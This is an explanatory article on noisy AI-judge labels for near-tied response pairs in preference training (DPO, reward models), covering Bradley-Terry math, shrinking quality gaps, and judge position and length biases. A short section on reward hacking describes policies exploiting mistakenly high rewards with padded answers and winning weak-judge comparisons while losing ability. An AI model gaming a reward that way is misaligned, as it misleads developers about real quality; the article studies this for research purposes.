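# Noisy AI preference labels on near-tied responses in late preference training

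## Preference training with AI labels, and what a near-tie is

Preference training is a stage in building a language model in which the model learns from comparisons between responses. It follows pretraining, where the model learns to predict text, and usually also supervised fine-tuning, where it learns to imitate good answers. A labeler picks the better of two responses to the same prompt, and an algorithm then adjusts the model to make responses like the chosen one more likely. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), developers use comparisons because people find it much easier to choose between two answers than to write an ideal one, and because qualities such as politeness or creativity have no single correct example to imitate.

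The first labelers were people, but human labels are expensive, so developers often use an AI judge, a language model that compares or scores the responses. Liu and colleagues describe this statistically as replacing the probability that a person would prefer a response with the probability that the judge does. How closely the two probabilities match therefore limits the quality of the training. They match least well when the responses are almost equally good, and such pairs tend to become more common as the model improves.

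### One round of training

Researchers call the model being trained the policy because it defines a probability distribution over responses, where π(y | x) is the probability that it answers prompt x with response y. A round is one cycle of sampling responses from the current policy, labeling them and training on the labels.

*Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024) gives an easy-to-follow example of a round. The team started with Llama 2 70B, an open model from Meta, fine-tuned on human-written examples. For each prompt, the model produced four different responses. A judge scored each one from 0 to 5, with a point for each of five criteria such as relevance and clarity. The judge was the same model under a different prompt, though most teams use a separate model. Its scores varied from one attempt to the next, so the team averaged three scores for each response.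 The highest-scoring response became the chosen one and the lowest-scoring became the rejected one. If the two scores were equal, the team discarded the pair.

This gave 3,964 preference pairs in the first round. The model trained on those pairs then wrote and scored the responses for a second round, which gave 6,942 pairs. GPT-4 judged the model trained on the first round's pairs to be better than its predecessor on 55.5% of test prompts and worse on 11.7%. It judged the model trained on the second round's pairs to be better than the one before it on 47.7% and worse on 12.5%.

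*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a variation with very short rounds, in which the policy answers a small batch of prompts, a selection rule picks some pairs of answers, the judge compares them, and the policy is updated before the next batch. Judges can be inconsistent even in a careful setup, as small projects such as *Grounding Language Models in Speech Does Not Fix "AI Flavor"* (2026) show. In that project, a model with 0.6 billion parameters wrote eight responses to each of 32 prompts, and the judge compared each of the resulting 382 pairs twice. Its two verdicts agreed on 307 pairs. The experimenters trained only on pairs from that group, which excluded about a fifth of the comparisons.

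At larger scale, a reward model, which gives each response a numerical score, often does the labeling. The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes using an in-house reward model to score sampled responses to writing prompts, while people build and label the pairs for instruction following. The full set has over 100,000 pairs, and the policy trains on each pair once.

### From choices to a loss function

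A label records only which response won. To learn from it, an algorithm needs some rule that connects wins with amounts of quality, and the usual rule is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that every response y to a prompt x has a hidden reward r(x, y), a number standing for its quality. The chance that one response beats another depends only on the difference between their rewards:

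$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The sign ≻ means "beats", and σ is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into a probability. If the better response leads by a reward gap of 2, it wins about 88% of comparisons, because σ(2) is about 0.88. With a gap of 0.2, it wins only about 55%. Out of 100 labels, about 12 favor the worse response at the larger gap and about 45 at the smaller one, even though the labeler has no bias. At a gap of zero, the label is a coin toss. The model has no outcome for "equally good". *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) addresses this limitation with older statistical models that add one.

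There are two common ways to train on such labels. The older one fits a reward model first. Write y_w for the chosen response, y_l for the rejected one, and φ for the reward model's adjustable parameters. The loss on one pair is

$$L_{\text{reward}} = -\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)$$

and training lowers its average over all pairs. If the reward model puts the chosen response ahead by 2, the loss is about 0.13. If it puts the chosen response behind by 2, the loss is about 2.13, and the parameters shift to reduce it. Reinforcement learning then trains the policy to earn a high score, minus a penalty:

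$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\big(r_\phi(x,y)\big) - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

Here π_ref is the reference model, a frozen copy of the policy that usually dates from the end of supervised fine-tuning. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's distribution has moved from the reference model's, and β sets the strength of the penalty for moving. The penalty is meant to keep the policy's outputs similar to the text the reward model was trained on, because the reward model is reliable only on such text.

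Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip the separate reward model. For any reward function, the policy that best solves the penalized problem has a known form. It takes the reference model's probability for each response, multiplies it by e^(r/β), and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. Turned around, this equation gives the reward in terms of the policy: r(x, y) equals β times the logarithm of π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x), plus a term that is the same for every response to that prompt. When two responses to one prompt are compared, the common term cancels. What remains is the implicit margin,

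$$m = \beta\,\big(\log \rho(y_w) - \log \rho(y_l)\big), \qquad \rho(y) = \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

where θ stands for the policy's parameters and ρ(y) is the factor by which training has changed the probability of response y. The margin measures how much more the policy has raised the chosen response than the rejected one since it left the reference model. The loss of direct preference optimization (DPO) puts m where the reward difference stood before:

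$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma(m)$$

With a larger β, the policy can reach the same implicit margin while staying closer to the reference model. At β = 0.1, the value that both Yuan's team and the Index developers used, a margin of 0.2 means that the odds of the chosen response over the rejected one have grown by a factor of e², or about 7. A margin of 2 means a factor of e²⁰, or nearly 500 million, which is less extreme than it sounds because the change can be spread over the hundreds of words in a response. At β = 0.5, the same two margins need factors of only 1.5 and 55.

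DPO remains in regular use; the *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes it as the step after supervised fine-tuning for models of 8 and 32 billion parameters. DPO weights each pair's gradient by σ(−m). At the start of training the policy equals the reference model, so m is zero and every pair has a weight of one half. The judge's label supplies only the direction of the update, so pairs that the judge separated easily start with the same weight as pairs it could barely separate.

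### When a pair is a near-tie

Whether two responses are nearly tied depends on how accurate the judge is. *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) contains a simple version of the argument. If a judge's score is always within δ of a response's true quality, the judge can reverse any two responses whose true quality differs by less than 2δ, because it may score the better one up to δ too low and the worse one up to δ too high. For example, a judge that errs by up to 0.5 points can reverse two responses that differ by 0.8 points, but not two that differ by 1.5.

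Real judges have no fixed limit on their errors, so the boundary between near-ties and other pairs is blurred. A near-tie is a pair whose true quality gap is small compared with the judge's error, so the same pair can be a near-tie for one judge and an easy case for another. For example, *JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) includes a test set of 350 pairs, each with one correct and one incorrect answer to a hard question, both from the same model. A program that checks the answers can tell them apart, but GPT-4o, a strong judge in 2024, did only slightly better than guessing, so these pairs were effectively tied for that judge.

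During training, developers can observe the judge margin, which is the difference between the scores that a judge or reward model gives two responses, but not the true quality gap. The margin contains the errors in those scores, but researchers who want near-ties for an experiment still have to use it. Chen and colleagues had a model translate each sentence 32 times and scored the results with BLEURT, an automatic measure of translation quality. They used the highest- and lowest-scoring translations as a clear pair, and the two different translations with the closest scores as a tied pair.

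The developers of Olmo 3, an open family of models, ran into this problem by accident. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that they replaced their judge, GPT-4o, with the stronger GPT-4.1 and also updated the set of models that wrote the responses. The new preference data brought no gain over the old and in some attempts made the trained model worse. They suspected that most of the new response writers were so capable that the chosen and rejected responses differed little on average. They did not isolate that cause in this first attempt, but it fits the definition of a near-tie, because a better judge can still produce worse labels if the quality gap shrinks faster than the judge's error.

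### Four things that people call noise

Papers on preference data use "noise" for at least four different things, and a remedy for one may do nothing for another.

Random label error means wrong labels whose direction is unrelated to any feature of the responses. Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, simulate it in three ways. One flips a fixed share of labels, another draws each label from a Bradley-Terry probability, and a third adds a random error to each response's score before comparing. The first method flips labels on clear pairs and near-ties alike, while the other two put most of their errors on near-ties, which is more like a real judge's errors. If a judge's errors are independent, a developer can reduce them by averaging several scores. In the calculation in *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference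 Optimization*, the number of scores needed grows with the square of the ratio of δ to the quality gap, so halving the gap requires four times as many.

Systematic judge bias is a consistent preference for some feature among responses of equal quality, so asking the judge again does not remove it. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of AI judges, measures one such bias, the preference for responses from the judge's own model or a related one. It takes how much more often a judge prefers those responses than human labelers do, then subtracts the same excess for six unrelated judges. GPT-4o-mini favored its own responses by 10 percentage points on average. GPT-5 favored GPT-4o-mini's by 5.3, although on one of the five criteria it leaned 6.2 points the other way. Length is another bias, which the *Olmo 3* developers observed in their own GPT judge. Many teams show a pair to the judge in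 both orders, which catches a preference for the first or second position but not a preference for longer answers.

People also disagree for good reasons. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, studied two datasets in which several people had judged every pair, and found real splits in 39% of the pairs in one and 24% in the other. Over 75% of the disagreements involved factors like verbosity, complexity or an unclear prompt. For example, two responses to a prompt asking whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift ran to 356 and 53 words, and some readers prefer the long answer while others prefer the short one. In work on human annotation more generally, *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) separates mistakes, such as a careless reading of the instructions, from differences of view that would remain however careful the annotators were. *Enhancing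 LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition* (2026) adds the distinction between systematic and random sources of error.

Finally, some pairs have no better response because both are equally good or equally bad. *PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) groups these under "tie", together with pairs for which its training method has too little evidence of a preference in either direction. Pairs with no better response can look much like real disagreement in the data, because both can split votes evenly, but people feel more strongly when they really disagree. In the datasets that Zhang and colleagues examined, 11% and 15% of all pairs had annotators with significant preferences in opposite directions, which a "tie" label would hide.

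It is impossible to tell from a single label which of these produced it, and they often occur together. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared 13 language models with human annotators on text classification, a simpler task than judging responses. The models matched a third person about 89% of the time on texts where two people agreed, and 66% of the time where the two disagreed. Some of what looks like model error on hard items is therefore due to ambiguity that also affects people.

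### What makes a label wrong

Counting wrong labels requires a standard of correctness, and studies use different ones. Some use the votes of a human panel. Others use questions whose answers a program can verify. Tan and colleagues take this approach, arguing that crowd workers under time pressure may prefer a longer or more plausible answer to a correct one. Verification works for mathematics and code but cannot determine which of two condolence letters is kinder. A third standard is a stronger reward model, which Gao and colleagues treat as the truth in their simulations. It can label any number of pairs cheaply, but it was trained on human preferences and reproduces their faults.

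Measured error rates depend on the standard that labels are compared with. Gao's team collected error rates from papers published in 2023 and 2024 and found that about 20 to 40% of preference labels, from both people and AI judges, disagreed with the standard in use. Carelessness doesn't explain all of this disagreement. When people split on a quarter or more of pairs, even a perfect judge would disagree with some of them, and a study that treats one person's vote as the truth counts each disagreement as an error.

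### Reward hacking and the central question

Reward hacking occurs when the measured reward rises while the true quality it stands for stalls or falls. Liu and colleagues explain that this can happen even with a reward model that is accurate on average, because optimization moves the policy toward the highest-scoring responses, including those whose scores are too high by mistake. As the policy shifts, it also starts to produce text that was rare or absent in the preference data, where nobody has checked the scores. This typically leads to repetitive or padded answers that score well but that people dislike.

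Oh and colleagues saw signs of this when they trained small models to be harmless using a deliberately weak judge. The trained models often won more than 90% of comparisons against their starting point according to that judge, but their accuracy on general ability tests fell, in the worst cases by more than 10 points. The win rates alone would have made the damaged models look successful. This evidence is indirect because ability tests do not measure harmlessness, and the drops varied widely between repeated runs.

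Random errors and systematic bias in the labels should contribute to such failures differently. Random errors point in no consistent direction, so they should mainly blur what the policy learns. A bias toward length or flattery consistently rewards those traits, and every round of training can push the policy further toward them. Near-tied pairs are more exposed to both problems because quality decides less of the label, leaving more to chance and bias. A training run that goes wrong on these pairs therefore does not show by itself which problem caused the failure. The central question is which harms come from random error and which from systematic bias, since the answer determines whether a developer should collect more votes on each pair or look for a different judge.

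## Why sampled responses grow closer in quality during training

Preference training tends to shrink the quality gaps it learns from. Each round makes the policy less likely to write the kind of response that lost, so the next batch contains fewer bad responses to compare with the good ones. Easy prompts and coarse scoring scales add to the effect.

### Measured gaps, round by round

*Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measures this narrowing most directly. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B for four rounds with the self-rewarding method of Yuan's team, in which the policy judges its own responses. GPT-4o-mini then scored the chosen and rejected responses from every round. Over the four rounds, the chosen response's lead in score fell to about a ninth of its original size. The policy's internal representations of the two responses also became more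 alike, as measured by the cosine similarity of the last layer's features, which are the numbers the network computes from a text just before it predicts the next word.

Using one fixed outside judge rules out that the gap shrank only because the policy's own scoring changed, but the policy still picked the pairs. If it became worse at telling its best response from its worst, the gap measured by the outside judge would have shrunk even if its responses stayed as varied in quality as before. The ninefold figure may therefore overstate how much the responses converged.

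The policy also kept improving while the gap shrank. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a test in which a judge compares a model's responses with GPT-4's, the policy's win rate rose from 6.0% before the first round to 11.0%, 15.7%, 17.1% and 19.7% after rounds one to four.

*Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (Tsai, Nanda and colleagues, 2026) provides a second set of data, from two models trained for three rounds with an iterative form of DPO. For each prompt, GPT-4o rated five responses from the policy and one of its own on a scale from 0 to 6. The chosen response needed at least 5 points, and the rejected one usually had to score at least two points lower. The table gives the average score gap in the pairs that met these criteria. The pair counts for Llama are calculated from published percentages.

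| Round | Llama 3.1 8B, average gap | Llama 3.1 8B, pairs | Mistral 7B, average gap | Mistral 7B, pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.06 | about 49,000 | 3.09 | 63,978 |
| 2 | 2.92 | about 38,000 | 3.10 | 50,911 |
| 3 | 2.95 | about 21,000 | 2.51 | 27,261 |

The gaps fell by about a quarter for Llama and a fifth for Mistral, much less than ninefold. These averages understate the convergence, because the two-point rule excludes pairs that come too close. The number of surviving pairs fell by more than half, even though every round used a third of the prompts. Some of the change may have come from the prompts or the scoring. GPT-4o's responses, which it had written in advance, averaged 4.86 in the first Llama round and 4.26 in the third, so either the later prompts were harder or GPT-4o gave its responses lower scores when the others were better.

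### Training narrows the range of responses

The formula behind DPO helps explain the narrowing, because the factor e^(r/β) lets high-reward responses crowd out the others.

Suppose a policy has three possible responses to a prompt, with rewards of 5, 4 and 2, and is equally likely to write each. Two random samples then differ by 1.33 points on average. With β = 1, after one round of perfect training, the best response's probability rises to 71%, the worst response's falls to 4%, and the average difference falls to 0.55. If the next round uses the new policy as its reference model, as in both experiments above, the difference falls to 0.22.

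Gaps in quality shrink when the policy runs out of better responses to find, so this example depends on there being a best response. If rewards followed a bell curve with no upper limit, the same formula would raise the average reward and leave the spread unchanged.

In practice, much of the narrowing can happen before preference training starts. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, sampled 16 responses per prompt from Olmo 3 models at each stage of training. They measured how far apart the responses were in meaning, using sentence embeddings, which are numerical summaries of a text's meaning from a separate model. Averaged over 15 tasks, the changes relative to the original pretrained model were:

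| Training stage | Instruct models (answer directly) | Think models (reason first) |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | −38% | −62% |
| DPO | −23% | −4% |
| Reinforcement learning | −5% | +4% |

Karouzos and colleagues link the difference to the training data. The Think models had learned from the outputs of only two teacher models, so DPO had little variety left to remove. Reinforcement learning applied to the pretrained model without the two earlier stages kept 93% of the variety.

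Responses can lose variety without growing closer in quality. Variety falls when wrong answers disappear, which directly narrows the quality gap, or when correct answers converge on one approach, which doesn't change the gap between right and wrong answers. To separate the two, the team repeated the measurement on correct answers only. On IFEval, a test of following instructions, 83% of the loss of variety remained, so most of it came from correct answers becoming more alike. On MBPP, a set of short programming tasks, only 38% remained, and the rest came from wrong answers disappearing.

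### Chosen and rejected responses improve together

When both responses come from the same policy, training improves both, and the rejected one usually has more room to improve. In Tsai and colleagues' Llama run, the average score of rejected responses rose from 1.68 to 2.67 over the three rounds. The average for chosen responses fell from 5.74 to 5.62, but it had little room to move because the rules confined them to scores of 5 and 6.

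Always using a human-annotated answer as the chosen response doesn't guarantee a quality gap either. Yang, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Noise Preference Optimization for LLM Self-Improvement via Synthetic Data*, examined a method that does this and treats the policy's answer as rejected. GPT-4o-mini rated about 30% of the policy's answers as equal to or better than the human-annotated ones in every round. One prompt asked for a review of a recently bought piece of clothing. The human-annotated answer was a refusal, on the grounds that the writer could not buy clothes, while the policy's answer praised a soft blue blouse. The team counts the policy's answer as better, although some readers would prefer the honest refusal.

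### Prompts and scales run out of room

Some prompts become so easy for the model during training that every sampled response is good. The clearest evidence comes from reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, where a correct response earns a reward of 1 and an incorrect one earns 0. A common method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), samples several responses to a prompt and scores each by how far its reward is above or below the group's average. If all the responses earn the same reward, the group provides no signal about which is better.

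*SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) treats this as a matter of probability. If each of g independent samples is correct with probability p, the chance that all of them earn the same reward is

$$P(\text{same reward}) = p^g + (1-p)^g$$

The chance that all eight sampled responses are correct is under 1% when the policy solves the problem half the time. It rises to 43% at a success rate of 90% and 66% at 95%.

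In *Save Your Saturated Data*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tracked prompts on which every sample was correct and found 443 new ones by step 80 of a training run. *EP-GRPO* (2026) describes a run on mathematics problems in which the share of training steps with identical rewards rose from 53.6% early in training to 61.8% late. That share includes groups in which every answer was wrong. *Faithful Mobile GUI Agents with Guided Advantage Estimator* (2026), a study of agents that operate phone apps, attributes the same pattern to coarse rewards combined with an increasingly predictable policy.

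An AI judge with a five-point scale has a milder version of this problem. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) extends the self-rewarding method by also training the policy to judge better, using comparisons between its own judgments. The researchers found that the responses differed so little that the scale often produced ties, and they had to average 11 judgments per response to separate them. As training went on, scores moved toward the maximum and further improvement became hard to detect.

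Part of that rise came from the judge. When the team had successive versions of the judge score responses from the same starting model, the average rose from 4.1 to more than 4.7 after two rounds, though the quality of those responses could not have changed. By the second round, the judgment with the higher score won 98% of the comparisons between judgments, which trained the judge to give higher scores. Scores clustered near 5 are therefore weak evidence that the responses are nearly tied, since they may still differ in ways the scores no longer reflect.

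Some qualities also reach their limit before others. *Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies models that draw diagrams of business processes. After reinforcement learning, the average score for correct syntax rose from 0.82 to 0.93, and the scores clustered tightly near the top. The average score for correct content rose only from 0.56 to 0.59, and those scores stayed widely spread. These spreads are across test cases, but if the same holds among responses to one prompt, a judge that mostly rewards good form will have little left to distinguish them by, even though they still differ in content.

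### Close in wording, in representation or in quality

Two responses can be close in wording but not in quality, or the reverse. "The capital of Australia is Canberra" and "The capital of Australia is Sydney" differ by one word, but only the first is correct. Two good poems about the sea can share almost no words and still be equally good.

These kinds of closeness also change separately during training. When the Olmo 3 Think models wrote stories, their variety of wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80 on one measure, while their variety of meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. In the experiment with human-annotated answers, many pairs were close in quality, but the policy assigned clearly different probabilities to the two sets of answers.

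The distinction matters for a mathematical result in *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models*. Write g_w for the gradient of log π(y_w | x), the direction in which to change the parameters to make the chosen response more likely, and g_l for the same direction for the rejected response. The gradient of the DPO loss on one pair is

$$\nabla_\theta L_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\,\sigma(-m)\,(g_w - g_l)$$

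If g_w and g_l are almost the same, raising one response and lowering the other nearly cancel out. Wang and colleagues bound the difference by the distance between the policy's internal representations of the two responses, h_w and h_l:

$$\lVert g_w - g_l \rVert \le C\,\lVert h_w - h_l \rVert$$

The proof uses a straight line from one representation to the other. C is the fastest rate at which the gradient changes on that line, so the total change cannot exceed C times the line's length.

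The theorem does not establish the team's conclusion that the gradient vanishes and training collapses as the representations converge. It gives only an upper limit on the gradient, which falls as the distance between representations shrinks if C stays the same. But C depends on the pair and on the policy's current parameters, and if it doubles while the distance halves, the limit doesn't change. The proof also treats the step from text to representation as a smooth, one-to-one change of variables, which is an idealization because text is made of separate symbols. The experiment measured cosine similarity, which does not depend on the length of the feature vectors, so it does not directly give the distance in the bound. The rising win rates show that training had not collapsed within four rounds.

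The bound also doesn't include response quality. A pair with similar representations may produce a small update even when one response is plainly wrong and the judge labels the pair correctly. Two equally good responses that take different approaches can produce a full-sized update, and the judge's errors determine its direction almost entirely.

### When gaps need not shrink

Quality gaps can grow at first on hard prompts. *Selective Rollout* (2026) reports on an agent learning household tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based simulator. The share of groups with identical rewards averaged 42% and fell slowly, consistent with the agent starting to succeed sometimes at tasks it had always failed. Developers can also replace prompts that become too easy. The system in *A-RSI* (2026) counts the prompts that still produce different rewards and changes the prompt pool when that count falls while accuracy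 rises.

Drawing more samples makes it more likely that at least one is noticeably better or worse than the rest. At a success rate of 95%, the chance that all samples are correct falls from 66% with eight samples to 19% with 32. If quality is graded and follows a bell curve, the best and worst of four samples differ by about 2.1 standard deviations on average, and the best and worst of 32 by about 4.1. If training halves the standard deviation, a developer who used to draw four samples needs about 32 to get the original gap back.

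The pairing rule also affects how close the paired responses are in quality. When Tsai and colleagues raised the number of samples from one to seven, usable pairs grew from 6,733 to 68,819, but the average scores of chosen and rejected responses barely changed. This was because their rule kept every pair that passed the threshold instead of only the extremes.

Sampling at a higher temperature makes the policy choose less likely words more often, which adds variety with less computation. *Save Your Saturated Data* tested this using only problems that the starting model always solved. The higher temperature raised the average test score of a 1.7-billion-parameter model from 28.9 to 29.7 but lowered that of a 4-billion-parameter model from 38.7 to 38.1.

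Sampling responses from several models can maintain a difference in quality if the models differ enough in ability. In the first Llama round run by Tsai's team, GPT-4o's responses averaged 4.86 and the policy's 3.28, but by the second round the two averages were almost equal. Mixing models of similar strength may add little difference in quality, as the Olmo 3 developers suspected of their data, and it may not add much variety either. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 25 models the same 100 open-ended prompts and found average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82 between different models' responses, against 0.1 to 0.2 for randomly paired responses. Asked for a metaphor about time, most models compared it to a river. A weaker model can supply clearly worse responses for longer, and Wang's team uses the policy's starting version for this purpose.

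## How judge error and judge bias depend on the quality gap

When two responses are nearly tied in quality, the label depends more on chance and on the judge's biases. Counting the wrong labels is not enough to tell which of the two caused them.

### A judge with one bias

Take a Bradley-Terry judge and give it a bias toward one surface feature, such as being the longer of the two responses. The log-odds of choosing response A, meaning the logarithm of the probability of choosing A divided by the probability of choosing B, are then

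$$\log\frac{P(A)}{P(B)} = \Delta + b f$$

Here Δ is A's true lead in quality, f is +1 if A has the feature and −1 if B has it, and b is the strength of the bias. If b = 1, having the feature helps a response as much as a quality lead of 1.

Suppose the feature occurs equally often on the better and the worse response. At a gap of 2, the judge picks the better response 95% of the time when that response has the feature, because σ(3) is about 0.95, and 73% of the time when the worse response has it, for an average of 84%. At a gap of 0.2, the figures are 77% and 31%, for an average of 54%.

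| Quality gap | Unbiased judge is right | Biased judge is right | Response with the feature wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88% | 84% | 61% |
| 1 | 73% | 69% | 69% |
| 0.2 | 55% | 54% | 73% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 73% |

At a gap of 0.2, the bias lowers the judge's accuracy only from 55% to 54%, but it changes which mistakes the judge makes. Half of the unbiased judge's wrong labels favor the response with the feature, compared with three quarters of the biased judge's. A developer who measured only accuracy would miss this difference and might conclude that the bias hardly matters.

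The last two columns of the table follow from a pair of formulas:

$$P(\text{right}) = \tfrac12\big[\sigma(\Delta+b)+\sigma(\Delta-b)\big], \qquad P(\text{feature wins}) = \tfrac12\big[\sigma(b+\Delta)+\sigma(b-\Delta)\big]$$

Swapping Δ and b turns one into the other, so the label depends more on quality when the quality gap Δ is larger than b, and more on the feature when Δ is smaller.

More votes from the same judge make the effect of its bias worse. If the majority of eleven votes decided each pair at a quality gap of 0.2, and chance errors were independent between votes, accuracy would stay at about 53%, while the response with the feature the judge favors would win 94% of the time.

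A bias can raise measured accuracy. If the better response has the feature in 80% of the pairs, the same judge is right 68% of the time at a gap of 0.2, compared with 55% for the unbiased judge. A length bias can therefore look like skill on a test set where longer answers are usually better. To detect it, a developer has to count how often the judge prefers the longer response among pairs where length and quality are unrelated.

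### Accuracy on close pairs

Some of the clearest figures date from 2023, when Meta trained one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety while developing Llama 2. Human annotators chose the better response in each pair and also graded how much better it was. The reward models agreed with them less at every step down in grade:

| Annotator's grade | Helpfulness model | Safety model |
|---|---|---|
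| Significantly better | 80.7% | 94.3% |
| Better | 67.5% | 76.3% |
| Slightly better | 60.9% | 65.7% |
| Negligibly better, or unsure | 54.7% | 55.3% |

The bottom row roughly matches the unbiased judge's result at a gap of 0.2. Reward model error doesn't explain the whole decline, because the annotators also agreed less with one another on similar responses.

AI judges follow the same pattern. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) compared GPT-4's verdicts with human votes on answers from six models. With ties excluded, agreement rose from 70% for pairs of models with similar strength to nearly 100% for the most unequal pairs.

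Jiang and colleagues collected ratings from 25 people for each of 750 individual responses to open-ended prompts, then compared the average ratings with scores from reward models and AI judges. The correlation dropped when they kept only responses of similar quality. This can happen even if the judges score each response as accurately as before, because errors of the same size obscure a small difference more than a large one.

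Pairs of responses sampled from the same model most resemble the pairs in a training round. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, paired correct and incorrect answers from the same model on five sets of checkable tasks. On average, the best reward model picked the correct answer 69% of the time and the best AI judge, Claude 3.5, 68%. On programming problems, Claude 3.5 was right only 54% of the time.

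Repeating a comparison shows how much of a judge's error varies between attempts. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had two small OpenAI models judge 29 pairs 50 times each. The responses were nearly tied, with average scores of 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts went against the judge's own majority. This figure includes position bias as well as chance, because the order of the responses also varied between attempts. On about three in ten pairs, the verdict never changed. Either a small but real difference in quality or a strong bias could explain this, and further repetition cannot show which.

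Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, measured how judges' consistency varies with the size of the quality gap. They used 200 school texts that teachers had compared for readability, and asked each judge about every pair in both orders. GPT-5.4-mini gave the same verdict in both orders for 66% of the closest quarter of pairs and 96% of the furthest quarter. Gemma 3 4B, a much smaller model, did so for 9% and 46%.

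Brocai and Becker argue that errors on close pairs do little harm when the goal is a ranking, because under the Bradley-Terry model, reversing a verdict changes the log-likelihood of the data by exactly the size of the quality gap. On this view, a judge that is reliable on clear pairs but decides close ones by length is much better than one that is reliable on close pairs but not on clear ones. This is a good argument about rankings, where the clear pairs determine most of the order, but it does not carry over to late preference training, where few clear pairs may remain and DPO initially weights every pair equally.

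*Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) also provides direct evidence that biases matter most when the judge is unsure. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff added irrelevant cues to comparisons, such as a fake citation or a claim that most people prefer one answer. To separate the effect of a cue from random error, they subtracted the share of verdicts that changed when they sent the original prompt again. Some of their judges were typed decision models, which return a probability for each allowed answer instead of writing text. In most tests, the cues reversed 30% of these models' verdicts given with a probability below 0.6, but only 3% of those above 0.9.

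The simple judge behaves similarly. An opposing cue worth 1 in log-odds can overturn a verdict with a probability of 0.6 (log-odds of 0.4), but not one with a probability of 0.9 (log-odds of 2.2). Stronger cues can reverse even confident verdicts. Rewriting the better answer in an emotional tone cut a typical decision model's accuracy from 99% to 42%, although the rewriting may also have made some answers less clear.

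### Position

Position bias is a judge's tendency to favor a response because it comes first, or second, in the prompt. Zheng's team tested for it on near-ties by calling GPT-3.5 twice for each of 80 questions and showing the two similar answers to a judge in both orders. GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders on 65.0% of the pairs, GPT-3.5 on 46.2% and Claude-v1 on 23.8%. Even a judge without position bias would have changed some verdicts by chance, because some of the answers were so similar that people could not tell them apart. But chance would have favored both positions equally, and GPT-4 favored the first answer on 30% of the pairs and the second on only 5%.

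In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) found that a stronger judge changed its verdicts less often when the order of the two responses was swapped. They tested judges on LLMBar, a set of 419 pairs designed to mislead them. The flip rate, the share of verdicts that changed, was 0.320 for Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, and 0.117 to 0.147 for four releases of the stronger MiniMax M2. The latest release had the highest rate of the four, so a newer version is not always more stable.

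The same judge can have different position biases on different tasks. When GPT-5.4-mini gave contradictory verdicts in Brocai and Becker's experiments, it favored the first text 97% of the time when judging readability but 3% when judging student essays. *BayesJudge* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 strongly favored the second summary when comparing summaries. Order affected its verdicts in 908 comparisons, and it chose the second summary both times in 794 of them and the first both times in one. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) reports that the same model chose one position only about 54% of the time on general chat questions.

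Randomizing the order of the two responses turns a judge's position bias into what is, for training purposes, random label error. The favored position then goes equally often to better and worse responses, to long and short ones, and to flattering and blunt ones, so the resulting mistakes don't favor any feature of the text. They still reduce accuracy. A judge with b = 1 for the first position is right 84% of the time at a gap of 2 and 54% at a gap of 0.2, just like the judge with a length bias. Random ordering does not reduce a preference for length, because a longer response is longer in either position.

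This works only if the order is independent of the responses. Lukassen and colleagues had to shuffle an existing test set because it always put the better response first, which would have made a judge biased toward the first position look accurate. If a training pipeline always put the current policy's response before another model's, the same bias would become a preference for the current policy.

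Asking a judge again with the responses in the same order does not reveal position bias either, but asking in both orders does. In tests by Norman and colleagues, Qwen 3 8B had the highest repeat reliability of any judge, at 0.992, but chose one position about 69% of the time. Its errors can be random across a shuffled dataset and still recur every time it sees the same prompt.

### Length

Judges choose longer responses more often than people do, especially when one response is much longer than the other. In *PRIMEAPE*, the twelve judges chose the longer response in 64.9% of comparisons on average, against 60.2% for the human labelers. On overall quality, judges and people favored the longer response almost equally often when the two lengths were within 25% of each other, but when one response was at least twice as long, the judges favored it 9.1 percentage points more often. Responses of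 nearly equal quality can have very different lengths, as the two necklace answers did. But longer responses also tend to have different content, so these figures do not prove that the judges were reacting to length itself.

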